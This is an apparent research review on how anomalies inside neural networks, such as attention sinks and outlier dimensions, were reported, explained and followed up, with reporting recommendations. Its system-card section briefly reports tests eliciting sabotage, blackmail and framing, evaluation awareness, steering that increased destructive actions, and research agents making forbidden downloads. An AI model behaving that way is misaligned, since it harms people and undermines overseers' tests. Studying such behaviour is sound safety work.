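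If none of 99 random networks scores as well as the trained one, p is 0.01. The choice of random network matters, because resetting every weight tests only whether training made a difference. Resetting one block or shuffling the labels tests something more specific. Massive activations pass the first test, since Liang and colleagues did not find them in an untrained model.

Showing that the network uses what researchers have found requires an intervention, which none of these checks involves. The most convincing interventions test a specific prediction. For example, Yona and colleagues predicted that particular neurons lengthen the hidden states of both the first token and the repeated words, and zeroing those neurons shortened both.

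## How long did the explanations take, and what brought them about?

Interventions like these often came years after someone first reported the pattern. The table gives three dates for each anomaly: the first clear report, the first mechanism with experimental support, and the first time people built, ran or inspected models differently as a result. An asterisk marks a date that depends on judgement. Gaps calculated from years alone are approximate.

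| Anomaly | First clear report | First supported mechanism | First change in practice | Report to mechanism | Mechanism to practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neurons | Nguyen and colleagues, 2016* | Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | Bricken and colleagues, 2023* | 6 years | 1 year |
| Attention sinks | Clark and colleagues, June 2019 | Xiao and colleagues, September 2023* | OpenAI, August 2025* | 4 years 3 months | 1 year 11 months |
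| Outlier dimensions | Luo, November 2020 | Bondarenko and colleagues, June 2023* | Dettmers and colleagues, August 2022 | 2 years 7 months | Practice came 10 months earlier |
| Outlier patches in vision transformers | Bondarenko and colleagues, June 2023* | Jiang and colleagues, 2025* | Darcet and colleagues, September 2023 | 2 years | Practice came 2 years earlier |
| Massive activations | Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024* | Yona and colleagues, 2025* | Qwen3-Next, 2025* | 1 year | Same year |
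| Under-trained tokens | Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023 | Land and Bartolo, 2024 | No clear date | 1 year | – |
| Sparse autoencoder error | Gao and colleagues, 2024* | None agreed | Google DeepMind, March 2025 | Still open | – |
| Growth of hidden states with depth | Heimersheim and Turner, 2023 | Only partial | No clear date | Still open | – |

The dates for attention sinks are the most debatable. Clark and colleagues proposed the no-op explanation in their first report, and Kobayashi and colleagues supported it with measurements in 2020. The explanation of why a no-op needs a sink under softmax came later. Bondarenko and colleagues tested it in June 2023, three months before Xiao and colleagues removed the first tokens and trained a model with a dedicated sink.

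When the method came into use depends on whether adding it to software counts. According to MIT HAN Lab, Intel added it to its software in October 2023, Hugging Face in December and NVIDIA in January 2024. OpenAI's models of August 2025 were the first major release with a sink mechanism built in. The explanation took four years, and if software counts, use began four months later.

Engineers had a remedy for outlier dimensions before anyone had a tested mechanism for them. The order is less clear if the 2022 experiment on token frequency by Puccetti and colleagues counts as a test of one. It identified a condition in the training text that promotes outliers, but not the computation that produces them. Explaining massive activations took three years longer if the count starts in 2021, when Timkey and van Schijndel saw such values in GPT-2.

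### Who cited whom

Xiao and colleagues did not cite the 2019 reports on BERT by Clark and colleagues and by Kovaleva and colleagues, Vig and Belinkov's "null attention" in GPT-2, or Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements. In an appendix, they plot BERT's attention for one sentence and present the heavy attention to [SEP] as their own finding. A version of the paper that mentions NVIDIA's adoption of the method still omits these references.

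Xiao and colleagues cited Bondarenko and colleagues' 2023 paper, which cites both BERT reports, so the earlier work was only one citation away. In a 2025 account for MIT HAN Lab, Xiao wrote that the phenomenon "wasn't entirely new" and quoted Clark and colleagues' description of it. The omission probably caused little delay, since the project began in the summer of 2023 and the paper appeared that September. But the team missed useful evidence, especially the finding that BERT's most attended tokens tend to have short value vectors.

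The language researchers who found outlier dimensions did notice each other's work. When Luo and colleagues revised *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) in 2021, they referred readers to Kovaleva and colleagues for the role of LayerNorm. Kovaleva and colleagues acknowledged Luo's work as independent and concurrent. Both teams connected the outliers to Ethayarajh's measurements of anisotropy.

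Quantization researchers found the outliers separately. In September 2021, Bondarenko and colleagues traced BERT's 8-bit problem to a few dimensions without citing either of these papers or Ethayarajh. They did cite a pruning study by Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky; Rogers and Rumshisky had also worked on "BERT Busters". They also cited Clark and colleagues' no-op explanation, and suggested that the outliers help heads direct attention to [SEP]. This linked the outliers to what would be named attention sinks two years later.

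Kovaleva, Rogers and Rumshisky were perhaps better placed to find this link, because all three had worked on both the 2019 paper about vertical stripes and the 2021 paper about outlier dimensions. But the 2021 paper did not connect the two observations. It cited the 2019 paper for BERT's redundancy and for how well an untrained BERT can learn a task, not for the stripes.

Dettmers and colleagues connected the two literatures on outlier dimensions in August 2022, 21 months after Luo's first report, by citing Luo, Kovaleva, Timkey, Puccetti, Bondarenko and their co-authors. They found that removing the outliers reduced the largest attention weight from about 40% to 20% on average, but they did not cite Clark and colleagues. Bondarenko and colleagues brought the attention and outlier papers together in 2023, and Sun, Chen and colleagues connected these to sinks and registers in 2024.

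In June 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues examined a vision transformer with 22 million parameters and found outliers at uninformative background patches. A head in the next layer concentrated its attention on these patches, whose value vectors were smaller than average. Three months later, Darcet and colleagues introduced registers and offered a different explanation, that the patches store information about the whole image. In a later version of their paper, Xiao and colleagues compared registers with attention sinks and suggested that softmax might be the more fundamental cause.

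### What preceded the follow-up

Only a practical failure fits the timing of both of the best-dated cases. Researchers had known for four years that models attend heavily to uninformative tokens when Xiao tried to make a model handle longer conversations and found that removing the first tokens broke it. Interest in outlier dimensions grew considerably when 8-bit storage failed for large models.

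But a failure does not always lead to an explanation, and a good workaround can make one less urgent. Bondarenko and colleagues reported BERT's 8-bit failure in 2021 and published their test of the cause 21 months later. In the meantime they had remedies that worked. For example, keeping 22% of BERT's activation sets in 16 bits raised its average score to 82.43, close to the original 83.06. Disappointing practical results led Google DeepMind to do less research on sparse autoencoders.

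A finding's practical use may also differ from what makes it interesting. In *llm int8 and emergent features*, Dettmers (2022) described pitching the same paper in two ways at a conference, one about running large models on less hardware and one about the strange outliers. Dettmers concluded that quantization research is like printers, in that people don't care about it but are happy when it works, so the post concentrates on the outliers.

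It is unclear whether naming an anomaly speeds up its explanation. Attention sinks had several names by 2019, including "no-op", "vertical stripes" and "null attention", but follow-up was still slow. Xiao took "sink" from graph theory, where it means a node with no outgoing connections. The name spread widely, but Xiao introduced it alongside a dramatic failure, a simple remedy and free code, so its effect is impossible to isolate. Since 2024, researchers have called what sparse autoencoders miss "dark matter", a memorable name, but they still have no agreed explanation for it.

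**Exact coordinates** clearly helped others repeat a result. Kovaleva and colleagues named dimensions 308 and 381 in BERT-base and listed candidates for other models, and Puccetti and colleagues studied the same two dimensions a year later. In 2023, a coordinate also helped Bondarenko and colleagues search for a mechanism. They found that dimension 180 had the most outliers in BERT's last layers. BERT's 12 heads each have 64 dimensions, so they assigned dimension 180 to the third head, where they found the idle attention pattern. The reasoning is loose, because the matrices that compute queries, keys and values mix all the dimensions, but it led them to a useful example. Exact coordinates did not always bring a quick explanation, however. Heimersheim and Turner reported growth rates and layer numbers for GPT-2 XL, and the reason for that growth is still a guess.

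Public weights made most of the later experiments possible, but nearly all the cases involve models with public weights, so they can't be why some explanations came faster than others. BERT's weights were public for all four years that attention sinks lacked a full explanation.

Kovaleva and colleagues could disrupt BERT by changing 48 numbers. They trained their own small BERT on two graphics cards, and estimated that all their experiments used 436.8 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Yet their ablation showed only that the model needed the outliers, not why training had produced them. They wrote that it was "not clear why these features emerge", and a tested explanation came two years later. Removing the first token from GPT-2's stored keys and values would also have taken little compute in 2019, but few people had a reason to try it then.

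Researchers who experiment on small models to save compute need confidence that the results will apply to larger ones. Dettmers warned in a post against generalizing from models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters to larger ones, but also suggested using trends across small models to make predictions. Much of the later evidence came from models far below that size, including the 109-million-parameter BERT that Bondarenko and colleagues retrained.

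Dettmers also speculated about what outlier dimensions do, but told readers to treat the idea with skepticism. If a dimension is always near −60, a later layer can multiply it by a positive weight to push an unwanted feature far below zero, where a non-linear function removes it. This resembles the later finding that massive activations act as constant biases.

Toy models have helped most clearly with superposition, which Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 and Elhage and colleagues demonstrated in a toy model in 2022. Sparse autoencoders followed within about a year. Toy models are probably most useful when people doubt that a proposed mechanism is possible. For attention sinks, Ran-Milo's simplified task came in 2026, after the main explanation. Tests on artificial activations have not settled what causes the error of sparse autoencoders.

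### What the history of science would predict

In 1831, the astronomer John Herschel described a method of discovery in which scientists calculate the effects of all known causes and subtract them from what they observe, leaving a "residual phenomenon" to explain. Herschel thought that advanced science progressed chiefly in this way. If he was right, anomalies should be followed up best where a theory is precise enough to show clearly what it leaves unexplained. The residual stream fits this account well, since the rotation argument predicts that no dimension should stand out.

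The error of a sparse autoencoder is an even more literal residual, but it has been hard to explain. Herschel held that an induction must be valid and comprehensive before its exceptions can be treated as new phenomena, which may explain the difficulty. If an autoencoder has learned the wrong directions, part of the error comes from its own mistakes.

*Kuhnian discovery* (Burger, 1997) summarizes Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal scientific progress and the replacement of basic assumptions. In Kuhn's account, scientists usually set anomalies aside during normal work, but a persistent anomaly can contribute to a crisis. Early BERT research fits the first part, since several teams excluded special tokens from their analyses. Kuhn also thought that an anomaly could become urgent by obstructing a practical application, which fits the case of the sliding window. The explanation of attention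 sinks followed from the softmax formula that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017, so it did not overturn the theory of transformers. The shift from neurons to directions as the main unit of analysis is closer to a change in basic assumptions, though Cammarata has recently disputed whether it was necessary.

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, a 1972 Scientific American article, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent asked what makes a discovery "ahead of its time". According to UC Press's description of a later book on the subject, he considered a claim premature if no simple series of logical steps connects its implications to accepted knowledge. Stent thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore such claims, since otherwise they would have to pursue too many false leads. His main example, Avery's work on DNA, was contentious, as the title of *Reply to Gunther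 Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity' of the Work of Avery* indicates.

By this criterion, the neuron that seemed to combine turtles and scuba divers was arguably premature in 2016. Researchers had no established account of why a network would mix unrelated concepts, and Nguyen and colleagues could not rule out a flaw in their method. Attention sinks were not premature, because the no-op explanation and the softmax formula were both available in 2019, and only a short argument separates them from the 2023 explanation. Sinks better fit the label "postmature", which historians sometimes use for a discovery that people could have made and understood earlier with existing methods, though that label is easier to apply in retrospect.

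Research on citations offers a way to measure delays. In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), Ke and colleagues proposed a "beauty coefficient" for papers that attract attention only after a long time. Let cₜ be a paper's citations in year t after publication, and let m be the year in which it receives the most. Their method draws a straight line from the first year's citations to that peak and compares the actual citations with the line:

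ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) · t / m

B = Σₜ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

where the sum runs from year 0 to year m. A paper with yearly citations of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 has B = 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. One with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 has B = 0.

Researchers read and cited the 2019 BERT papers, but sometimes for other results, as when Kovaleva and colleagues cited their own paper. These citation trails suggest that the delays did not arise because papers were ignored, which would have given the first reports high coefficients. A paper can have a low coefficient while one of its observations receives little attention. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) calls whatever awakens a sleeping paper its "prince". Xiao and colleagues did the most to popularize the phenomenon that Clark and colleagues had described, but without a citation to the earlier paper, theirs would not appear as its prince.

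### Why the gaps may mislead

Most anomalies in the table are there because they led to major findings. Anyone looking for the origins of attention sinks will find Clark and colleagues, but few people look for the first report of a pattern that never became important. Such successes seem to be rare among scientific papers in general. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a Sleeping Beauty. That figure does not apply directly to anomalies inside neural networks, but it is a reason not to treat every neglected oddity as a likely discovery.

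Hindsight also makes first reports look clearer than they were. Later experiments make it easy to recognize Clark and colleagues' remarks on [SEP] as a description of attention sinks, but in 2019 those remarks were one observation in a paper that also covered grammar and other attention patterns. People who search with the modern explanation in mind will tend to find earlier precursors, and therefore longer delays.

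Recent anomalies seem to have been explained faster, partly because any slower explanations haven't been found yet. By December 2026, an anomaly first reported in 2023 could have gone unexplained for at most four years, so one that will take six years to explain is currently listed in the table as unexplained. The number of researchers and tools has also grown since 2016, which might shorten the gaps regardless of the quality of the first report.

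There are also too few cases to separate the causes. The table has only eight anomalies, while six factors that are each present or absent allow 64 combinations. Several of the anomalies share researchers and models, and attention sinks and massive activations are partly the same phenomenon. The counterexamples show that a name, public weights or exact coordinates are not enough on their own, but the successes cannot show how much any one of them helped.

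## Which reporting practices help a puzzle get recorded and followed up?

People reported all eight anomalies in the timeline without being able to explain them. These cases cannot show how many other observations went unpublished, or what would have led people to publish them. Most of the evidence on those questions comes from other fields.

### Why puzzles stay unpublished

*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced 221 survey experiments that a US programme ran for social scientists from 2002 to 2012. The programme lists every study it has carried out, so its record is unusually complete. Only 20% of the experiments with null results, where the data did not support most of the hypotheses, appeared in print, compared with about 60% of those with strong results.

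Most of this gap arose before any editor saw a paper. The researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, and they were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results. Once written up, null and strong results had a similar chance of publication, roughly 57% and 63% on these figures. When Franco and colleagues asked for reasons, 26 researchers with unwritten null results replied in detail. Fifteen thought such results had no chance of publication, even if they found them interesting, and nine had turned to other projects. Two had later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

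This is social science, and a null result, the absence of an effect someone was testing for, differs from an anomaly, which is often a pattern nobody was testing for. Both may go unreported because neither fits the paper the researcher had planned to write, but this is an analogy and hasn't been measured.

A puzzle can also go unnoticed in a published paper if the researchers present a guess as the explanation. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) gives the example of batch normalization, an older relative of LayerNorm. The paper that introduced it attributed its benefits to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of activations during training, but never specified how to measure those changes. Some later work suggests that the explanation is wrong, but another paper had meanwhile repeated it as "well-known".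 Steinhardt lists two similar passages from his own papers, and he and Lipton admit they had been reluctant to label a core part of an argument as speculative.

Research on outlier dimensions has a milder example. The abstract of *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* says that the outliers disappear in a model without position embeddings. Only the body of the paper reports that this model had a perplexity of 354.0. The paper concludes there that the outliers are tied directly to position, but it does not discuss whether a model that had learned so little would form outliers at all. Someone who read only the abstract would probably think the question was settled.

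Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that the field's rapid growth has contributed to these habits by thinning the pool of experienced reviewers. They recommend that papers state clearly which problems remain open, because this encourages follow-up and stops others from neglecting a question they wrongly believe is solved. They base this advice on their experience as researchers and offer no data on whether papers that list open problems receive more follow-up.

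### Reporting a pattern before anyone understands it

Some researchers may hold back an observation because they have no accepted way to measure it. Olah and Jermyn argued in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024) that interpretability is too young for this to be a good reason. Researchers in a mature field can choose a number that distinguishes the few plausible hypotheses, but those in a new field don't yet know which hypotheses to consider. For example, a physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear reactions.

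They worry most that summary statistics can hide what a researcher should see. They cite Anscombe's quartet, a group of datasets that look very different when plotted but have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation. Summary statistics can easily hide massive activations too. In a text of 1,000 tokens, one activation of 3,000 adds only 3 to the average of its dimension and leaves the median almost unchanged. They also describe their own team's test of a new penalty for training sparse autoencoders. The summary statistics looked promising until the team inspected individual features and found that the statistics were misleading.

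Olah and Jermyn propose deciding whether an unexplained pattern is worth taking seriously by looking for a "signal of structure". This is structure in the observations that must come from the object itself rather than from measurement or another source, even if nobody understands it. Their model case is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells. The cells were too detailed to be a flaw in the microscope, and they would be convincing even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of uninteresting samples and left them out.

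People readily see patterns that are not there, and Olah and Jermyn agree that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work. But they argue that numbers protect against this less than they seem to, since a careful measurement of the wrong quantity is still wrong. They also insist on checking every possible source of the structure. Some saliency maps, for instance, look highly structured but mostly reproduce the outlines of the input image.

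The second part of the reply is more convincing, but it makes the method less qualitative than it sounds, because a researcher usually needs a control, such as a network with random weights, to find out where the structure comes from. Annotators saw real and often striking patterns in BERT's neurons, but similar patterns appeared for random directions. A signal of structure is therefore a reasonable basis for reporting an observation, but a poor one for believing an interpretation of it.

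### Where researchers record their puzzles

Footnotes and appendices cost the least effort, and they keep an observation next to the data and methods it came from. They are also easy to miss. When Luo and colleagues trained their own RoBERTa model, its largest value was usually in dimension 81, whereas in the published model it was always in dimension 588. The explanation, that outliers land in different dimensions when training starts from different random weights, is in a footnote. It is one of the more useful clues in the paper, because it implies that no particular dimension has a fixed job. (The conclusion does mention it again.)

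Workshops make observations more visible. Clark and colleagues published their observations on [SEP] at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language networks. Rogers and Rumshisky, who co-wrote "BERT Busters", also helped found the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, which began in 2020. Such a workshop is better suited to reports of failed methods than to reports of unexpected patterns, though it could take both.

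Informal notes and forum posts are faster than papers. Olah's remarks on "dark matter" appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* in July 2024, and Engels and colleagues had taken up the phrase by the end of the year, although they used it for something else, which is a risk with vivid names. Lipton and Steinhardt report that Google Scholar's first result for "covariate shift" was the batch normalization paper, which uses the term differently from the statisticians who coined it. Forum posts can also draw objections within days, as when other researchers questioned Bushnaq's estimate of how much compute a reconstruction loses. The forum post on "SolidGoldMagikarp" led to a systematic study in about a year, but so did some anomalies reported in ordinary papers, so posting on a forum may not be why the follow-up was quick.

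### System cards

AI companies publish system cards that describe the abilities and safety tests of many new models. Some cards now include observations from inside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 compares several stages of the model's later training and examines the sparse autoencoder features whose activity changed most. Most of the changes it shows fit the purpose of the training. For example, features for scepticism about supernatural claims became more active in tests of whether the model agrees with users too readily.

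One change, a significant rise in a feature for spiritual and metaphysical content across a broad range of test transcripts, had no such purpose, and the card does not explain it. Elsewhere, the card reports that Opus 4.6 showed less spiritual behaviour, such as unprompted prayer, than the previous model. The first finding compares stages of one model's training and the second compares two models, so they do not contradict each other, but they leave it unclear whether the rise had any visible effect.

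It is good that Anthropic recorded this, but the researchers chose examples that were notable and interpretable, which tends to exclude anomalies. If another feature's activity had changed dramatically and nobody could say what it represented, it would not have qualified.

The same card gives a fuller account of "answer thrashing", in which the model switches back and forth between two answers during training. In one geometry problem it repeatedly calculated 24, wrote 48, and complained about doing so. Anthropic often saw this when the training data rewarded a wrong answer. The researchers traced the computation backwards and found that a feature for saying "48" was already active while the model was reading the problem, so the model had apparently memorized the wrong answer. This explains the conflict, but not why a feature for panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing and also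 in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. The team estimates that this feature was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, excluding spurious cases.

An observation in one system card can lead to an experiment in another. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported a sharp rise in features for evaluation awareness, the recognition that a situation is a test. For Opus 4.6, the team suppressed such features to see whether the model would behave worse when less aware of being tested. In three tests designed to elicit sabotage, blackmail or framing someone for a crime, the rate of bad behaviour stayed close to zero. In a broader audit, suppressing one of these features made the model noticeably more willing to cooperate with misuse.

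Later cards contain more material of this type, some of it surprising. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, pushing the model's activations towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, while pushing them towards negative emotions reduced such actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model also has a dated changelog. One day after publication, the company removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model. A visible correction like this helps anyone who later relies on the record.

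A precise number can still leave readers unsure what happened. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 32–36% for three other models. A score of 6 or more means that internal readouts connected the awareness to a concrete choice. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the wording is confusing and that the card does little to estimate the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

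*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting template that would address part of this complaint. The template includes baselines, guidance on which interpretations are valid, and any unresolved disagreements about the results, with the evidence on each side. It is meant for evaluations of AI systems in general, but the item on disagreements would also suit an unexplained observation about a network's internals.

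### Logs kept by AI research agents

AI agents now run many experiments and can record far more than a person would. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which describes four attempts at autonomous research, advises researchers to log everything. The agent using its template lists the work it completed, the decisions it made and the files it changed, without deleting or summarizing earlier entries. The template also includes an instruction to focus exclusively on actions. An agent that followed this literally would have no place in the log for observations, such as one value in a hidden state being a thousand times larger than the rest.

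The system in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), which does research on navigation for four-legged robots, comes closer to recording anomalies for follow-up. It keeps unresolved hypotheses and failed explanations in structured records from one batch of experiments to the next. A separate component that imitates one researcher's taste decides what to pursue. The researchers ran the system with and without that component, so they tested the effect of imitating taste but not the value of the records.

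An observation recorded in a log can still be hard to find. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that scientists need a log of prompts and actions, but also need to know what evidence supports each claim and who or what accepted it. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a case in which the relevant evidence had survived but was scattered across separate experiments. The project used auditing agents to search such records, and the agents also helped find errors and forbidden downloads.

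An AI agent might not follow up a puzzle. In two case studies from July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found that experts considered the agents' initial hypotheses interesting, but that the agents struggled to find a new direction once experiments had refuted those hypotheses. An unexplained observation would be most useful at that point. Models have improved quickly since then, so the finding may already be out of date.

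### How often single reports lead anywhere in medicine

Medicine has recorded isolated oddities for much longer. Doctors publish case reports of single patients, and national and international databases collect suspected side effects of drugs from doctors, pharmacists and patients. Researchers then search the databases for drugs that appear with a particular symptom unusually often. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio,

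ROR = (a / b) / (c / d)

where a is the number of reports for the drug that mention the symptom, b the number that do not, and c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. If 12 of a drug's 1,000 reports mention hearing loss, compared with 4,000 of a million reports for other drugs, the ratio is about 3.

Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for follow-up studies of 56 newly suspected side effects of 24 drugs and found none that confirmed a suspicion. One later study, on a possible link between antivirals and miscarriage, found no association with adverse birth outcomes. Other publications had cited the original papers a median of seven times, but none evaluated the suspected side effects in detail, so citations are evidently a poor sign that someone has followed up a puzzle.

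Case reports did slightly better. In an earlier survey of 63 case reports of suspected side effects, Loke and colleagues found that 52 had not been evaluated in detail almost six years after publication. Controlled studies supported three, which is 5% of all the reports and 27% of the 11 evaluated reports. The share that describe real side effects could lie outside this range, because people do not choose at random which reports to test.

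False alarms are likely in this field because the analysis takes so little effort. The data are free, an online calculator gives the ratio in seconds, and nobody has to state a hypothesis in advance. A researcher who makes 500 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 25 false alarms. The same applies to neural networks: BERT-base has 768 dimensions in each of 12 layers, so testing each one at 5% would flag about 460 of them even if none was special. Agents that scan models could easily produce more apparent anomalies than anyone can check.

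Follow-up is far more common where it is part of the routine. *Unknown adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reports in a hospital setting* covers 295 suspected pairs of drug and reaction that nobody had described before. Doctors ran further tests, such as scans or biopsies, for 83% of them. The tests strengthened the suspicion in 54 cases and ruled it out in 13. The two sources are not directly comparable, because the hospital's tests looked for other causes in a patient who was already there, which is much easier than establishing that a drug causes harm in general. But running a control while the model is still loaded, the closest equivalent for a network, is just as convenient.

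### A short report for dimension 557

These problems suggest what a short anomaly report should contain. The table shows an example for the outlier that Luo first reported in BERT, using the evidence available in 2021. "To add" marks details that a reader would need but that are missing from the paper's main description.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | BERT-base, downloaded from the Hugging Face library. To add: cased or uncased, and the exact release |
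| Location | Dimension 557 of the hidden state, after each of the 12 layers. To add: whether the count starts at 0 or 1 |
| Frequency | Smallest of the 768 values in 96.60% of 3.68 million vectors, from film reviews and Quora questions. To add: its typical size and how much it varies |
| Controls run | A separate program for loading the weights gave the same result, and larger and smaller versions of BERT have similar outliers. To add: an untrained BERT, and several trained from different random starts |
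| Explanations rejected | A fault in the library; an outlier in the vectors for tokens or text segments, which have none |
| Best guess | The vector for the first position contains a large negative value, and LayerNorm spreads the effect to every token. Confidence: 40% |
| Code | Two lines, below |
| Test that would settle it | Train several BERT models that mark position only by rotating queries and keys, and that predict text about as well as the original. If a dimension like 557 still appears, position embeddings are not necessary for it |

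The 40% is invented, as an example of how a careful researcher might have expressed doubt. The following code, run on one text at a time, prints the share of vectors in which dimension 557 is the smallest, counting from zero:

```python
h = torch.stack(model(**text, output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states[1:])
print((h.argmin(-1) == 557).float().mean())
```

If all 768 dimensions behaved alike, each would be the smallest in about 0.13% of the vectors. The observed share is about 740 times as high, so chance is not a plausible explanation, even allowing for thousands of comparisons.

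An anomaly is easier to follow up when the report includes the exact model version and whether dimensions are numbered from zero or one. Kovaleva and colleagues found outliers in dimensions 308 and 381 of uncased BERT-base. If two teams report different outliers without giving the exact version, a reader cannot tell whether they examined different weights or just defined outliers differently. A reader who starts counting from the wrong number will inspect a neighbouring dimension and probably find nothing.

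Filling in the best guess also exposes a gap in the explanation. For BERT, Luo and colleagues point to LayerNorm's learned scale. In the first LayerNorm of each layer, dimension 557 has the largest scale in the first three layers and one of the six largest in the first ten. But a large scale magnifies positive and negative values alike. If the normalized value in dimension 557 were positive about half the time, it would be the largest value about as often as the smallest. It is almost always the smallest, which requires either a strongly negative learned shift or a normalized value that is nearly always negative. Anyone with the model can print the shifts in seconds, so this is a sensible check to run before training new models.

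The proposed test would take more compute, but it would not rely on a model that had hardly learned the language. Judging by later models, position embeddings are probably unnecessary. But those models differ from BERT in many other ways, so only a matched comparison would settle the question for BERT.

### What more reporting would cost

The most serious cost is time spent on false leads. Suppose that one report in 20 is real, which is close to the share of case reports that later studies supported, and that a proper follow-up takes ten working days. Following up all 20 then takes 200 days for one real finding. If every reporter first spends one day on a control that eliminates three quarters of the false leads, the total falls to

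20 + 10 × (1 + 19/4) ≈ 78 days

All the numbers except the first are invented, but they show why it is probably worth putting more effort into the row for controls than into the rest of the table. Whole communities can follow a false lead. Lipton and Steinhardt mention N-rays, which attracted their own research field after the discovery of X-rays but turned out not to exist.

Reviewers are also scarce, and formally reviewing every oddity would make the shortage worse. Reporting oddities in notes, forum posts and appendices largely avoids this problem because the checking is left to whoever wants to use the observation, but readers then have to judge quality for themselves.

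Another objection is that strict requirements could suppress the observations they are meant to preserve. Readers of an early draft told Lipton and Steinhardt that a fast, noisy research process may make more progress than a slow, careful one. The two agree that the 2012 paper behind the breakthrough in image recognition was right not to wait for ablations, although several of its techniques later proved unnecessary. But they reply that most of their standards take only a few extra days to meet, and that they would rather see an idea shared than withheld if it cannot meet them. Anomaly reports should likewise be shared even if the entry for "explanations rejected" is blank.

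Credit is a smaller problem than it may appear, because a dated note establishes who saw the pattern first. Someone else may still solve the puzzle and receive most of the attention, as arguably happened with attention sinks. Pointing readers to concurrent work, as Luo and colleagues did, takes little effort and helps them find the rest of the evidence.

Commercial secrecy is harder to overcome. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, training data or methods for Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. An outsider therefore cannot complete the first two rows of the table for such a model, let alone run the code. Companies can still describe what they saw and publish tools that work on open models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did both in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce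 Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They reported findings from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, checked them with independent methods, and released their code, along with trained versions for open models. Companies also have a growing reason to keep good records. Lindsey notes that Anthropic, for example, increasingly has to explain the causes of unwanted behaviour to the public.

### Practices with evidence and practices that are only plausible

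The support for these practices is very uneven:

| Practice | Evidence that it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing with random directions or an untrained network | Experiments in which convincing results failed the comparison | The right comparison depends on the claim |
| Giving the exact model and dimension | Later teams reused published coordinates | A handful of cases |
| Writing up unwelcome results at all | In social science, most null results vanished at this stage | An anomaly is not a null result |
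| Making follow-up part of the routine | 83% of suspected reactions in a hospital received further tests | The tests were easier than general follow-up studies |
| Listing open problems, stating a confidence, using a template, or keeping agents' logs | None beyond experience and argument | Nobody has compared results with and without them |

Only the first practice has direct experimental support in neural network research. It prevents mistakes but does not necessarily lead to an earlier explanation.

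A large conference could test the template fairly easily. The organizers would randomly choose half of the accepted papers and request a short report with each on anything the researchers had observed but could not explain. Two or three years later, they would count the follow-up studies in each half. The effect would have to be large or the conference very big. If 2% of papers without the template led to a follow-up study and the template raised this to 4%, the organizers would need about 1,140 papers in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
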